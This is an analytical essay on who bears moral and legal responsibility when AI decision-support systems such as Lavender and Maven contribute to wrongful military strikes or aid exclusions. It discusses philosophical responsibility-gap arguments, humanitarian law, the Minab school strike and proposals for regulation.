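"Responsible" here means open to blame. Step 6 follows only if the list of people is complete, but the list omits suppliers and ministers. Robillard (2017), in *What the Present Debate About Autonomous Weapons is Getting Wrong*, sets out a version of the argument in order to reject it. He separates it from worries about proliferation or abuse by governments because, under this argument, autonomous weapons are wrong in principle, however well governments behave.

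### Where the argument comes from

Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004) describes how people usually assign responsibility for machines. If a machine works as its maker specified, the operator is responsible for what it does, because the manual described what to expect. If the machine is defective, the manufacturer is responsible. For example, a man who burns down his house with an ordinary candle is to blame for the fire, but the candle's maker is to blame if the candle explodes.

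Matthias argues that neither the operator nor the programmer may be responsible for what a learning machine does. He imagines a Mars rover that records how each stretch of ground looked and how hard it was to cross, then uses those records to choose its route. If the rover falls into a hole, the operator gave no command that sent it there, and the programmer can reply that the algorithm was sound and that the rover acted on data it gathered on Mars. Matthias concludes that society must either give up such machines, which he thinks is unrealistic, or accept a responsibility gap.

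*Killer Robots* (Sparrow, 2007) applies the problem to war. Sparrow imagines an autonomous aircraft that knowingly bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons to surrender. The programmers may have warned the buyer that it could attack the wrong people, and if it learns, it may make choices they could neither predict nor control. The commander accepted a risk, as with artillery shells that land off target, but a shell does not choose whom to hit. Punishing the machine makes no sense unless it can suffer. Sparrow compares such weapons to child soldiers, who are too independent for their commanders to control but too immature to bear the blame. Using the weapons is therefore unfair either to the people they kill or to the officer who takes the blame.

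Adding a human reviewer changes the argument. Matthias rejects a human check on a program that diagnoses lung cancer because the program is meant for places without experts. That reason doesn't apply to an army with hundreds of targeting staff, although they may be too few for the number of files. Sparrow accepts that requiring human approval avoids his dilemma in the short to medium term, but he expects the pace of battle to end this requirement. He adds that a version of the problem remains when a fighter pilot relies on a display that marks another aircraft as hostile. The pilot controls whether to fire but may have no way of knowing that the display is wrong.

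When a reviewer is involved, the dispute is mainly about foresight, and the commander is harder to excuse. Sparrow grants that if a weapon is autonomous only in the sense of being unpredictable, it may be similar enough to artillery that the commander remains responsible. A program that scores people from 1 to 100 lacks the stronger autonomy he has in mind, because it does not choose its own ends. A proxy means test does not even learn after analysts fix its weights.

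### Did nobody have control or foresight?

A reviewer who can reject a recommendation has control, at least in the plain sense. What the reviewer can foresee depends on the job. If B., the officer who spent about 20 seconds on each of Lavender's names, could have looked further, his ignorance was avoidable and therefore a poor excuse. A reviewer with 72 seconds for each file and no second source has a better excuse, but whoever set that pace could foresee that errors would get through.

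Premise 3 fails when the error comes from a choice that the designers had reason to question, such as counting civil defence workers as Hamas operatives. Matthias's cancer program is deliberately set to favour false alarms, because missing a cancer is worse, and he thinks it unfair to blame the programmer for a false alarm if everyone knew the program's limits. The same setting in a targeting program would put more civilians on the list, and its designers could predict that without knowing who they would be. Sparrow's point about warnings still applies, however, and designers who report the error rate honestly pass much of the responsibility to those who use the program anyway.

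Himmelreich (2019), in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, argues against premise 4. He holds that a commander controls an outcome if it would occur in all relevantly similar situations in which the commander gives a certain order, and would not occur without the order. Suppose one name in ten on a program's target list is wrong and reviewers catch none of the errors. If a commander orders attacks on 1,000 of the names, some are practically certain to hit the wrong people, about 100 on average, and none will if the commander gives no order. The commander therefore controls whether the program's errors kill people, even without controlling which people they kill.

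Himmelreich's argument is weakest on foresight, which it deliberately sets aside. If the commander's staff had reported an error rate of one in 1,000, and the commander had good reason to believe them, the commander would have the same control but a much better excuse. The argument also covers only commanders who could have chosen not to use the system.

*The Start Button Problem* (2025) argues more simply that the person who started the weapon can be blamed, even if its behaviour was unpredictable, because nothing would have happened without a human decision to start it. But this applies equally to a careful commander, a reckless one, and a technician who switches the system on under orders. The paper also places responsibility with the last person whose will contributed to the harm. With a decision-support system, that person is usually the reviewer, so the argument tends to absolve the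 commander who set the threshold.

### Can someone accept responsibility in advance?

In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens propose "blank check" responsibility, in which a person of sufficiently high standing accepts responsibility for whatever the robots do. Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard defended a related idea in 2022, which they call a moral gambit. As *A Moral Bind?* (2023) summarises it, armed forces may use an autonomous weapon only if someone has accepted responsibility beforehand for actions that nobody could have predicted or intended. Taddeo and Blanchard reject the gambit for lethal weapons.

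A general who signs a commitment to accept blame for an automated system's decisions has a strong reason to demand thorough tests, and the relatives of anyone the system kills know whom to ask about the death. But accepting blame does not make a person blameworthy. If a court lets a father serve his son's prison sentence, it punishes an innocent man. A general can deserve blame for approving a system without knowing enough about it, but that is true with or without a signed commitment.

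### Must a responsible person be at fault?

In *AI and Responsibility*, Kiener rejects premise 1 for one kind of responsibility. He borrows a case from the philosopher Bernard Williams in which a lorry driver runs over a child through no fault of his own. The driver deserves no blame, but it would be callous of him to treat the death as bad luck that has nothing to do with him, and he owes the parents an explanation. Kiener's rule is that anyone who causes a harm they had a duty to guard against must answer for it, even if they did everything right. By this rule, harm caused by AI usually has too many responsible people rather than too few.

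The original argument is about blame, so this does not refute it. Kiener himself says that a person who must answer for a harm can escape blame by showing due care. If an air force bombs a family's house by mistake, the family might hear many sincere explanations and still find nobody at fault.

Tigard (2020) argues in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* that technology has not opened a gap in moral responsibility. He therefore disagrees both with pessimists who want to halt automated systems and with optimists who want to bridge the supposed gap. He sees moral responsibility as a flexible practice that can adapt to new technology. But a society can change whom it blames without making the blame deserved, and a large organisation might create a responsibility gap even if technology does not.

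Other critics deny premise 7. *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci 2021) discusses Simpson and Müller's argument that bridges sometimes collapse even though everyone took reasonable precautions, and society accepts that nobody is to blame. Simpson and Müller would accept the same of AI if its failures are as rare as technology allows and the risk to each person is as low as possible. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that nobody has settled what reasonable care means for such systems, which is the question in dispute. The comparison is also flawed because people at risk from bridges generally benefit from them, whereas a civilian in Gaza bears the risk of Lavender's errors and gains nothing from the system.

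If the officers' account of Lavender is right, its errors left no responsibility gap. People chose the training examples, lowered the threshold and cut short the checks, and they believed that about one name in ten was wrong. A gap arises only in the rarer case where the designers tested the program properly, the commander had good reason to trust the results, the reviewer consulted independent sources, and the program was still wrong. Many people would call a death in that case an accident of war and say that nobody should be blamed. Sparrow accepts that such accidents happen, but he objects to weapons that typically leave nobody to hold responsible. The evidence does not show that targeting programs are weapons of that kind.

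### Shared blame, missing evidence and the nearest operator

Suppose an analyst leaves an old address in a file, an engineer includes doubtful training examples, a commander lowers the threshold and a reviewer skips a phone call. Together these lapses kill a family. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands. It may be hard to say how much blame each person deserves, but all four are at fault, so there is no responsibility gap.

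Voting can make it harder to tell who is responsible, even without software. Suppose three officers vote separately on whether a man is a fighter and whether he is at home, and a rule orders an attack if both propositions pass. One officer thinks he is a fighter who has gone out, another thinks he is at home but not a fighter, and the third thinks he is a fighter and at home. Both propositions pass by two votes to one, so the rule orders an attack that two of the three would have rejected. Those two can say they thought it was wrong, and the third can say that one vote was not enough to order it. *Higher-Order Responsibility* (2025) cites a proof by Braham and van Hees that if a group decision procedure leaves no gap in responsibility and does not fragment it among the members, a single person must determine the result. That is a good reason to require a commander's approval, provided that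 the commander actually makes the decision.

Sometimes a person is at fault but outsiders cannot find out who. The US military never released its second review of the attack on the farm workers at Barisha, so nobody outside the military knows how the commander came to treat their vehicle as hostile. Better records would help. *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026), from DKI APCSS, a US defence institute in Hawaii, argues that human decisions under stress have always been opaque. It suggests that AI systems could record what information someone considered and which options they rejected, providing evidence against a commander. That is plausible if investigators get the records, but a log of what was on the screen would not prove that Ben, the reviewer who approves everything without looking, had read it.

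The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for cases in which blame falls on the nearest human operator, who had little control over what happened. The operator absorbs the blame and so protects the technology and the organisation behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the passengers. A reviewer with 72 seconds for each file could easily be blamed in this way, because their name is on the approval.

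Limiting what operators can do may not shift blame to the AI or its developer. *Don't blame me* (2026) describes an experiment on people overseeing an AI system with software that restricted how they could intervene and was sometimes wrong. Participants' views of how responsible the AI and its developer were did not differ between conditions. Such opinions can be mistaken about who deserves blame, but they affect whom an army or aid agency disciplines.

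Santoni de Sio and Mecacci divide the responsibility gap into four types, and only the first is about blame. The examples in the table apply their categories to targeting and aid.

| Gap | What is missing | Targeting | Aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Anyone open to blame | Everyone took due care and the program was still wrong | The same, but a family loses its food |
| Moral accountability | People who can explain their own part | A reviewer can only repeat the score | Field staff do not know the criteria |
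| Public accountability | An explanation to the public | The military withholds its review | An agency keeps its formula secret |
| Active responsibility | People who recognise and fulfil their duty to prevent harm | A reviewer sees himself as a stamp of approval | A clerk regards errors in the list as someone else's job |

Punishing a reviewer does not close the other three gaps. The public may still not know why the program chose that house, and the next reviewer may be just as badly trained. Simple formulas can create these gaps too, since, as Santoni de Sio and Mecacci point out, a bureaucracy can produce them without machine learning.

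### One wrong file among 101

Suppose that Ana, the careful reviewer, and Ben now work in separate units. Each receives 101 files and approves them all. In each set, 100 files are sound, but one names a man who is not a fighter, and the attack kills him and his family. Ben had approved his files without opening any of them. Ana had watched the footage and phoned an analyst, but the analyst had relied on the same false report as the program.

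Ana is not to blame if she had no sign that the report was false, though by Kiener's rule she owes the relatives an account of what she did. Ben is to blame for skipping the check, which was careless because he did not know what it would reveal. His carelessness may not have caused the deaths, since Ana did check and was misled. But he was just as careless with the other 100 files, which were sound only by luck. He wronged all 101 people by exposing them to the risk of being killed by mistake, even though only one of them died that way.

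For either reviewer, the 100 sound approvals do not make up for the wrong one, just as a driver who hits a pedestrian cannot make up for it by having stopped for others. The 100 sound files were also too few to give Ana a good reason to be less careful with the last one.

Now suppose Ben's commander sends his unit 6,000 files in a shift, too many to check properly. If one file in 101 is wrong, about 59 of these will be. Ben cannot tell which ones, but a commander who knows the error rate can predict roughly how many. The commander then bears most of the blame. Ben is still partly to blame, because he knows he is signing for checks he has not made and could say so. How much blame he bears depends on what he would suffer for refusing.

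### A starving family dropped from the list

After a donor cuts funding, an agency has to reduce its ration list from 400 households to 300, and a clerk uploads the new list. One of the 100 households dropped is starving, but its entry in the register still includes the wages of a son who left a year ago. The clerk did not write the formula, set the cut-off or visit the family.

The clerk could refuse to upload the list, but then 300 other households might miss their food. Analysts can estimate a formula's exclusion error in advance, so she and her managers can foresee that the list contains errors, but she can't tell which households it has wronged. If her screen shows only registration numbers, the person who designed a process with no check on dropped households deserves more blame than she does. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci describe a similar change in public administration, where software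 has moved discretion from caseworkers who met people face to face to IT experts and data analysts whose work the public rarely sees. But if the mother has phoned her, the clerk knows about the error, and it would be wrong to upload the list and tell nobody.

Many people believe that killing someone needs a stronger justification than failing to save them. If so, an officer who doubts that a man is a fighter should not approve the attack. The clerk's doubts are harder to act on, because keeping a household that can manage may mean dropping one that can't. That doesn't mean she may take less care. The children may die in either case, and the care a decision requires also depends on how easy it is to check and whether anyone can undo a mistake. The officer has to check before the attack, while the clerk can upload the list on time and then have someone telephone the dropped households over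 the next few days, starting with the oldest entries. If that call comes a month later, she or her managers have failed the family almost as badly as if nobody had called.

"Failing to help" may also be too mild a description. A refugee family that is not allowed to work has come to depend on the ration, and other agencies may have stayed away because this one was feeding it. Cutting the family off can therefore leave it worse off than before the agency arrived. A warring party that stops food from reaching people also does more than fail to help, because it causes the shortage.

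The shortage explains why 100 households lost their rations, but this family was among them because of a false entry. If the formula had correctly ranked it 350th in order of need, the clerk would not have wronged it by applying the cut-off. The family could still complain about the donor who withdrew the money, or the manager who chose a cut-off over smaller rations for everyone. With correct data, however, the agency would have dropped a less needy household instead, as impartiality requires. The shortage therefore excuses the clerk for cutting 100 households, but not for ignoring an error she knows about.

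*Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* argues that responsibility gaps are sometimes an advantage of autonomous machines. Applied to rationing, the argument would be that a formula spares staff the guilt of choosing between hungry families when every choice is terrible. That is a real benefit to a clerk who has done nothing wrong. But the gap would also excuse the manager and the donor, who did make choices, and a clerk who feels no responsibility for the list has less reason to report problems with it.

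### Is it disrespectful to sort people by score?

Some critics would object to scoring people even if every name on a target list were right and every ration went to a household in need. In *AI-based targeting in armed conflict*, written for the campaign group Article 36, Guyot and Moyes (2026) argue that such systems risk treating people en masse "as objects to be processed". They want states to stop using AI-driven systems as a basis for target recommendations, and people to have a right to keep their data out of them. Sparrow argued in 2007 that the least an army owes its enemies is that someone accept responsibility for the decision to kill them. In *Robots and Respect*, Sparrow later developed this into an objection that autonomous weapons fail to express respect for enemy combatants.

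A published reply, also titled *Robots and Respect* (2016), argues that widely accepted weapons are no different, since a gunner who fires at map coordinates knows nothing about the people there. This is a fair answer to an objection that singles out autonomous weapons, but it is a weaker defence of a scoring program. Somebody has already found a reason for the attack before the gun is fired, whereas a score may be the whole reason for attacking a particular man.

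A better reply is that people may do this sorting worse. Soldiers can choose targets out of grief, and village committees can deny aid to people they dislike. A formula treats people with identical records alike, which is also a kind of respect. This reply is strongest when the officials who would otherwise decide are prejudiced or show favouritism, and weaker if the program learned from examples those same officials chose.

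Part of the objection still holds. A man who shares a chat group with a militant gets a higher score because of what other people in such groups have done, and he has no chance to explain why he is in it. An aid agency can make up for this by showing a household its entries and correcting them when the family objects. An armed force will not invite a suspected fighter to appeal, so the nearest substitute is a reviewer who looks for evidence that he is a civilian, which takes far more than checking that he is male. The objection is much weaker when a score is used only to choose which file an analyst opens first, and the analyst then judges the man on evidence about him. To justify banning that use too, Guyot and Moyes have to rely more on their other argument, that in practice these systems have led to more attacks with little human scrutiny.

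## Who answers in law for a wrongful attack

A commander can deserve blame for a wrongful attack without having committed a crime. A criminal court can convict only if it finds that a particular person broke a particular rule with the state of mind the rule requires. A state may owe compensation even if none of its officers is guilty. A program cannot be the defendant in either kind of case, so prosecutors and victims have to pursue the people who planned the attack, their government, or the company that supplied the software.

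The main written rules on attacks are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that more than 170 states have joined. The United States and Iran signed but never ratified it, and Israel did not sign. Customary law, meaning general practices that states accept as binding, still requires all three to observe distinction, proportionality and precautions, although they dispute some of the details.

### What "everything feasible" requires

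Under the protocol, those who plan or decide on an attack must do "everything feasible" to verify that the target is military. This duty applies to a reviewer who can approve a target as well as to the general above. According to the Red Cross's 1987 commentary on the protocol, they must seek more information if they have even slight doubt.

Neither the protocol nor customary law sets a minimum probability that a man is a fighter before anyone may attack him. If there is doubt, attackers must treat him as a civilian, and the Pentagon's law of war manual has contained a similar presumption since 2023. A high score does not remove the doubt if staff know that one in ten names on the list is wrong and they could easily find out more.

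Suppose a program lists 1,000 men, of whom 100 are civilians, and a 12-minute check of each man would identify 60 of the civilians. Checking everyone would take 12,000 minutes, less than two shifts for the unit of ten reviewers described earlier. If none of the men is about to attack or disappear, a force that skips the check has not done everything feasible. If it does the check and still kills some of the other 40 civilians, it may have complied with the rule, because the rule requires it only to do what is feasible.

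Military considerations count towards what is feasible, so a patrol under fire is expected to check less than a headquarters that has planned an air campaign for weeks. Haste is a weaker excuse when the attacker chose the date. A government can argue that surprise saves its own soldiers' lives, which is a good reason to attack on a certain night but not to include unchecked targets in the first wave.

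Lawyers have long accepted that commanders may rely on their staff, since commanders cannot verify everything themselves. In 1999, during NATO's air war against Yugoslavia, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. Intelligence officers had mistaken the building for an arms agency, and their databases still listed the embassy at its old address. A committee advising the prosecutor of the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia concluded that the aircrew were not responsible for being given the wrong target, and that senior leaders had relied on wrong information from another agency. It recommended against a criminal investigation.

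A commander who relies on software has a comparable defence only if there was good reason to trust it for that purpose. Somebody should have tested it on similar files at the threshold now in use. The commander also needs to know what the program does not check, such as the age of a photograph, because otherwise he or she may rely on a check that does not exist.

### Why proportionality resists calculation

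Software can help planners estimate how many civilians an attack will kill, from the size of the bomb, the strength of the building and the number of people inside. The military advantage that planners must weigh against those deaths depends on the commander's plan. Destroying a bridge may bring a large advantage the day before an enemy advance and very little a week later.

Even with good estimates of civilian harm and military advantage, there is no common measure for comparing them. The Yugoslavia committee thought it unlikely that a human rights lawyer and an experienced combat commander would give them the same relative weight. In its 2003 judgment against Stanislav Galić, the Bosnian Serb general who besieged Sarajevo, the tribunal asked what a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position could have expected. That test rules out absurd answers but leaves many hard cases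 unresolved.

A single estimate of civilian deaths can also hide the range of possible outcomes. Suppose one attack is certain to kill five civilians, while another has a 95 percent chance of killing nobody and a 5 percent chance of killing 100. The average is five in both cases. A commander might reasonably accept one attack and refuse the other, but they look the same on a screen that displays only the average.

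A casualty limit fixed in advance ignores the military advantage of each attack. Suppose a force allows up to 15 civilian deaths for any junior fighter. One fighter guards a warehouse at weekends, and another is about to fire rockets at a town. Bombing either man at home would kill ten civilians. The limit permits both attacks, although bombing the guard's home is very probably excessive. If soldiers could attack the guard on his way to work, when he is alone, the duty of precautions would rule out bombing his house even if the civilian deaths were not excessive.

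Such a limit is lawful as an additional restriction, for instance if any attack above it needs a general's approval and every attack below it still gets its own assessment, but it cannot replace that assessment. The limits of 15 or 20 deaths that Israeli officers described would be unlawful if officers treated them as sufficient permission to attack. The army denies working this way, and only the files could show which account is right.

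Jessica Dorsey and Marta Bo, two international lawyers who study AI in targeting, criticise decision-support systems partly because they encourage staff to treat a qualitative judgment as a quantitative one. A number on a screen looks objective, and an officer may do no more than compare it with the limit. The argument for estimates is that they make judgment more disciplined. An officer who has to write down an estimate of eight deaths cannot later claim to have expected none, and commanders in different sectors can compare their decisions.

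The defence is persuasive about estimating deaths, if someone later compares the estimates with what happened. If a unit predicts an average of two deaths per attack and investigators count six, its commander can no longer rely on the predictions. But Dorsey and Bo's criticism still applies to weighing those deaths against military advantage. An officer who records eight expected deaths should also have to write down what the attack is meant to achieve and why that justifies eight deaths, because the program cannot supply that reason.

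### War crimes and the dispute over recklessness

Many breaches of these rules are not crimes. The table shows the main ways to hold someone accountable for a wrongful attack on a recommended target.

| Route | What someone must prove | Where it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|
| War crime | A person attacked civilians, or caused clearly excessive harm, with the required state of mind | The officer believed the program |
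| Command responsibility | Subordinates committed a crime that a superior failed to prevent or punish | No subordinate committed a crime |
| State responsibility | A state's forces broke international law | No court has jurisdiction |
| Claim against a supplier | A defect or knowing assistance contributed to the harm | Immunities, secrecy, and the customer's own choices |

The International Criminal Court (ICC) normally requires proof of intent and knowledge to convict. For the crime of attacking civilians, the accused must have meant to attack people who were civilians. An officer who sincerely believed a man was a fighter because a targeting program flagged him did not intend to attack a civilian, even if the belief was careless. For a disproportionate attack, the accused must have known that the attack would cause clearly excessive harm. The ICC's judges have interpreted knowledge of a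 future result as virtual certainty, which excludes someone who only saw a risk and took it.

The Yugoslavia tribunal applied a lower standard in Galić's case, holding that attacking civilians "wilfully" includes doing so recklessly, but that negligence is not enough. A reckless person is aware of a substantial risk and goes ahead anyway, while a negligent person should have been aware of it but was not.

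American practice has been closer to the ICC's view. In October 2015 an American gunship attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. The US military found that its personnel had broken the law of armed conflict, but General Joseph Votel said the strike was not a war crime, because nobody had intended to attack a hospital. The military disciplined 16 people but prosecuted none.

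The choice of standard could decide the case of Ben, the reviewer who approves every file without opening it. If his superiors have told him that one name in ten is wrong, he knows there is a substantial risk each time he approves a name, and a court that accepts recklessness could convict him. Under the ICC's standard he would probably be acquitted, because each person named is 90 percent likely to be a fighter. If nobody has told him about the errors, he may be only negligent.

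His commander is in a different position, because over many such attacks, some are practically certain to hit civilians. A prosecutor could argue that the commander therefore knew that civilians would die as the targets of attacks. The defence would reply that every large air campaign contains some mistakes, and that expecting mistakes is not the same as intending to attack civilians. This argument is strong if the commander did what was feasible to find the errors, but much weaker if the commander cut the checks to get more targets. No international court has settled the question for a program with a known error rate.

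### The UN mission's findings on Minab

On 28 February 2026, an American attack killed more than 150 people, most of them children, at the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, Iran. The site had once been part of a military compound. On 17 September, the Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Iran, a group of experts working for the UN Human Rights Council, reported "reasonable grounds to believe" that the United States had committed a war crime.

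The mission first attributed the attack to the United States, largely because of the weapons used. No other party to the conflict had Tomahawk missiles, according to Truthout's *UN Inquiry Finds US Strike on Minab, Iran, That Killed 123 Children*. Because the missiles hit the school more than once, the experts concluded that it was "the intended point of impact" and had not been hit by a stray missile. They also considered it clearly identifiable as a school and found no evidence of military use.

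On precautions, the mission found that American forces had relied on inadequately verified intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site, according to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*. They had also failed to update their targeting databases or examine public information that would have revealed the school. The New Republic's *U.N. Finds Trump Likely Committed War Crimes in Iran War* quotes the mission's conclusion that the United States "failed in its obligation to do everything feasible to verify" the target. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) had reached a similar conclusion in March, after the press reported that the data was outdated.

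Whether a breach is a war crime depends on the attacker's state of mind. The mission found that the failure to update and verify "went beyond mere negligence", because the United States was "aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object" and acted recklessly. The Yugoslavia tribunal drew the same line between recklessness and negligence. As evidence, the experts cited public statements in which, in their view, American leaders gave low priority to protecting civilians and obeying the law. Common Dreams' *UN Experts Say US War Crimes Likely in Iran School, Sports Complex* reports that Pete Hegseth had promised to dispense with "stupid rules of engagement".

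Those statements are good evidence of an attitude, but they do not show that anyone who planned this attack knew that the file on this building might be wrong. The mission also attributes awareness to "the United States", whereas a criminal court would have to find that a named officer or official was aware. The mission's standard of proof is also lower than a criminal court's, and Washington did not answer its requests for information.

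The mission classified the Minab attack as indiscriminate, a term that under Protocol I covers attacks not directed at a specific military objective. A precise missile aimed at one building that planners wrongly thought was military does not clearly fit that description. In March, by contrast, the mission found that Israel had intentionally attacked a civilian object when it bombed Evin prison in Tehran in 2025 (Farge, 2026, *UN report says Israeli airstrike on Iran prison is a war crime*). At least at the ICC, that crime requires more than recklessness about whether the target is civilian, so the mission may have had to choose a different one for Minab.

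Lawyers who do not dispute the mission's other findings have criticised this part. Opinio Juris' *The Iran IIFFM’s Unconvincing War Crimes Analysis* (2026) accepts that all sides have committed war crimes, but faults the mission's reasoning. Rona (2026), in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission’s Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, thinks the experts could have said more to make their case convincing.

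A Pentagon inquiry may hold better evidence. The Hindustan Times, relaying a Bloomberg report based on unnamed officials, writes that some staff relied too heavily on AI, especially the Maven Smart System, and expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. The order for an overwhelming first assault had also shortened the time for finalising targets, and there had been cuts to the staff who work on protecting civilians. If the officials are right, this evidence could help both the prosecution and the defence. Expecting Maven to catch old data helps to show that staff knew such data was a risk. But if they believed the program was dealing with that risk, they may have been negligent rather than reckless. A prosecutor would need to know who told them that Maven would flag old data, and whether anyone had tested it.

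The United States has not accepted responsibility, and the Pentagon has not published its findings. Officials have said that American operations comply with the law of armed conflict. In June President Trump said that "nobody" had attacked the school on purpose, but an attack can be reckless without being deliberate. The UN experts reached a conclusion similar to their one about the school after an attack the same day on a sports centre in Lamerd, which killed 22 people by their count. US Central Command denies having attacked that city.

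The UN mission cannot bring criminal cases, as CNA's *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (2026) notes. About 120 states belong to the International Criminal Court, but the United States, Israel and Iran do not. The UN Security Council could refer the attack to the court, but the United States could veto the referral. Iran could make a special declaration accepting the court's jurisdiction over the war, which would also allow the prosecutor to examine Iran's conduct. In Gaza, by contrast, the court claims jurisdiction over crimes committed by anyone, because Palestine joined the court in 2015. Israel disputes this.

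### Commanders who did not give the order

Command responsibility allows a court to convict a superior for subordinates' crimes. Under the ICC's statute, the prosecutor must prove that a military commander had effective control over the forces and knew, or should have known, about the crimes. Proving that a commander should have known is easier than proving intent. The prosecutor must also prove that the commander failed to take necessary and reasonable measures to prevent the crimes, stop them or refer them for investigation.

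Command responsibility applies only if a subordinate has committed a crime. A general might ignore reports that reviewers approve everything in 20 seconds. If each reviewer was merely negligent, there is no crime for which the general could answer under this doctrine, however careless the general was. A program does not count as a subordinate, since it cannot commit a crime. If a commander lowered the threshold or abolished the checks, prosecutors would do better to charge the commander for those orders, but they would then have to prove the commander's own state of mind.

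### States and compensation

A claim against a state does not require proof that any individual is guilty. Armed forces are part of the state, so their conduct counts as the state's own. If they broke international law, the state owes reparation, and it cannot avoid this by blaming the software or a junior officer's mistake. The claim still requires a breach, so there may be no claim if a family was killed because of a reasonable mistake made after a proper check.

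Finding a court is harder. The International Court of Justice can hear a dispute between states only if both have consented. Iran sued there over the airliner that the USS Vincennes had shot down, relying partly on a friendship treaty that the United States has since ended. The two governments settled in 1996, and the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of Iranian victims without admitting liability. American courts cannot hear most claims of this kind because Congress has kept the government's immunity for wartime combat and for harm suffered abroad.

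Some national courts are more open, and the state's records can decide the outcome there. In 2022 the district court in The Hague ruled that the Netherlands had unlawfully bombed a walled farmhouse in Afghanistan's Chora valley in 2007, because the state could not adequately explain why its forces had considered the house a military target. If other courts take the same approach, a state that can produce a score of 87 but not the evidence behind it would have a weak defence.

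### Claims against the supplier

A company might be liable because its product was defective, or because it knowingly helped to commit a crime. A targeting program is defective if it displays a ten-year-old satellite image with today's date. If the program shows the correct date and the staff ignore it, the mistake is theirs. Cases in between depend on what the supplier promised. Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and said there was no evidence that its software was at fault over Minab.

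According to a source quoted in the same report, Palantir built tools after the attack to recheck intelligence and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers might have missed. Such tools were therefore possible, but this does not prove that the company had a duty to supply them earlier. If the staff expected Maven to find old data and Palantir thought that was the customer's job, the contract and the training materials would be the main evidence of who was responsible for it.

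Victims are unlikely to succeed in suing either the government or the manufacturer in an American court. In 1992 a federal appeals court dismissed a suit by relatives of people killed when the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. They had sued the government and the makers of the ship's combat system. The court reasoned that those fighting a war owe no ordinary duty of care to the people they direct force against. A 1988 Supreme Court decision also protects contractors if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the product met them, and the company disclosed the dangers it knew about. This rule is reasonable for a helicopter part that the military designed, but less so for a commercial program whose workings the military may not understand.

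Company staff face criminal liability only in extreme cases. The International Criminal Court can try people but not companies, and it can generally convict someone of assisting a crime only if they acted for the purpose of facilitating it. An engineer who sells a general planning tool will rarely have that purpose, but one who lowers a threshold on request, knowing that the customer attacks everyone who scores above it, is closer to meeting that test.

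### Talks on an autonomous weapons treaty

Most diplomatic effort has gone into autonomous weapons. In November 2026 the states that belong to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers, held a review conference in Geneva. They gave a group of government experts two more years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding (News, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty*, 2026). They did not agree to negotiate a binding treaty, although 163 states in a UN committee had called for negotiations on an instrument the month before.

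The convention works by consensus, so one state can block a decision. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that about 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, and that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the approach. Brazil, Austria and five other states had proposed formal negotiations. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible.

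Opponents of new rules argue that humanitarian law already governs every attack, so an attack on a school is no more lawful because a program proposed it. News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) likewise points out that autonomous weapons do not operate "in a legal vacuum". Opponents also argue that a ban based on today's technology could outlaw weapons that would spare civilians, and that less scrupulous enemies would ignore it.

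Minab supports part of this argument. If the UN mission is right, the United States broke an existing rule, and a new treaty that it did not join would have changed little. But current law does not specify how much checking is enough when a program supplies most of the evidence. One army may consider a 20-second look sufficient while another requires two independent sources, and both can claim to have done everything feasible. More precise rules could settle how much checking is required without changing the basic duty.

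The International Committee of the Red Cross wants states to prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that directly target people, and to restrict the rest. Human Rights Watch, which helped found the Stop Killer Robots campaign, also supports a binding treaty. Such rules would fill a gap, because an autonomous weapon may have no reviewer who knows which person it will attack. They would not cover a system like Lavender as the officers described it, since an officer approved each name.

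### Rules for systems that only recommend

Proposals that do apply to decision support address different gaps.

| Proposal | Gap it would narrow | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| End AI-based target recommendations | Reviewers approving names they cannot check | Old data and hasty human analysts |
| Legal review of software | Nobody examining the program before use | Misuse after the review |
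| Extend the US directive to decision support | Programs that rank targets falling outside it | No rights for victims |
| Records of each review | Missing evidence | Who may see the records |
| Compensation without fault | Families with no claim after a reasonable mistake | Punishment of the guilty |

The most far-reaching proposal is the campaign group Article 36's call to end AI-based target recommendations. This would rule out scores like those Lavender reportedly built from weak signs. It might not have saved the school in Minab, because a filing error in an ordinary database could have had the same result. States would also have to agree on what counts as a recommendation, since even a program that sorts reports by urgency influences what gets attacked. And if a careful army could use such a program to find mistakes its analysts miss, a complete ban would lead to more deaths. The ban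 is easier to defend for programs that score people than for those that compare a proposed target with a list of schools.

The group takes its name from an article of Protocol I that requires states, before adopting a new weapon, means or method of warfare, to determine whether its use would be unlawful. A missile clearly qualifies, but it is less clear whether a program that ranks names does, and a state can say that the program is just office software. If the article did cover the program, someone would have to ask what it was trained on and whether it shows the age of its data. Lawyers would have to repeat the review whenever commanders changed the threshold or the supplier changed the model.

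The Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons requires testing and, for many systems, approval by senior officials before development and again before use. Extending it to programs that only rank targets would close a gap in U.S. rules without waiting for a treaty. It would still be an internal policy that a later defense secretary could weaken. It would also have to define "appropriate levels of human judgment" before an inspector could say that a 20-second review is too short.

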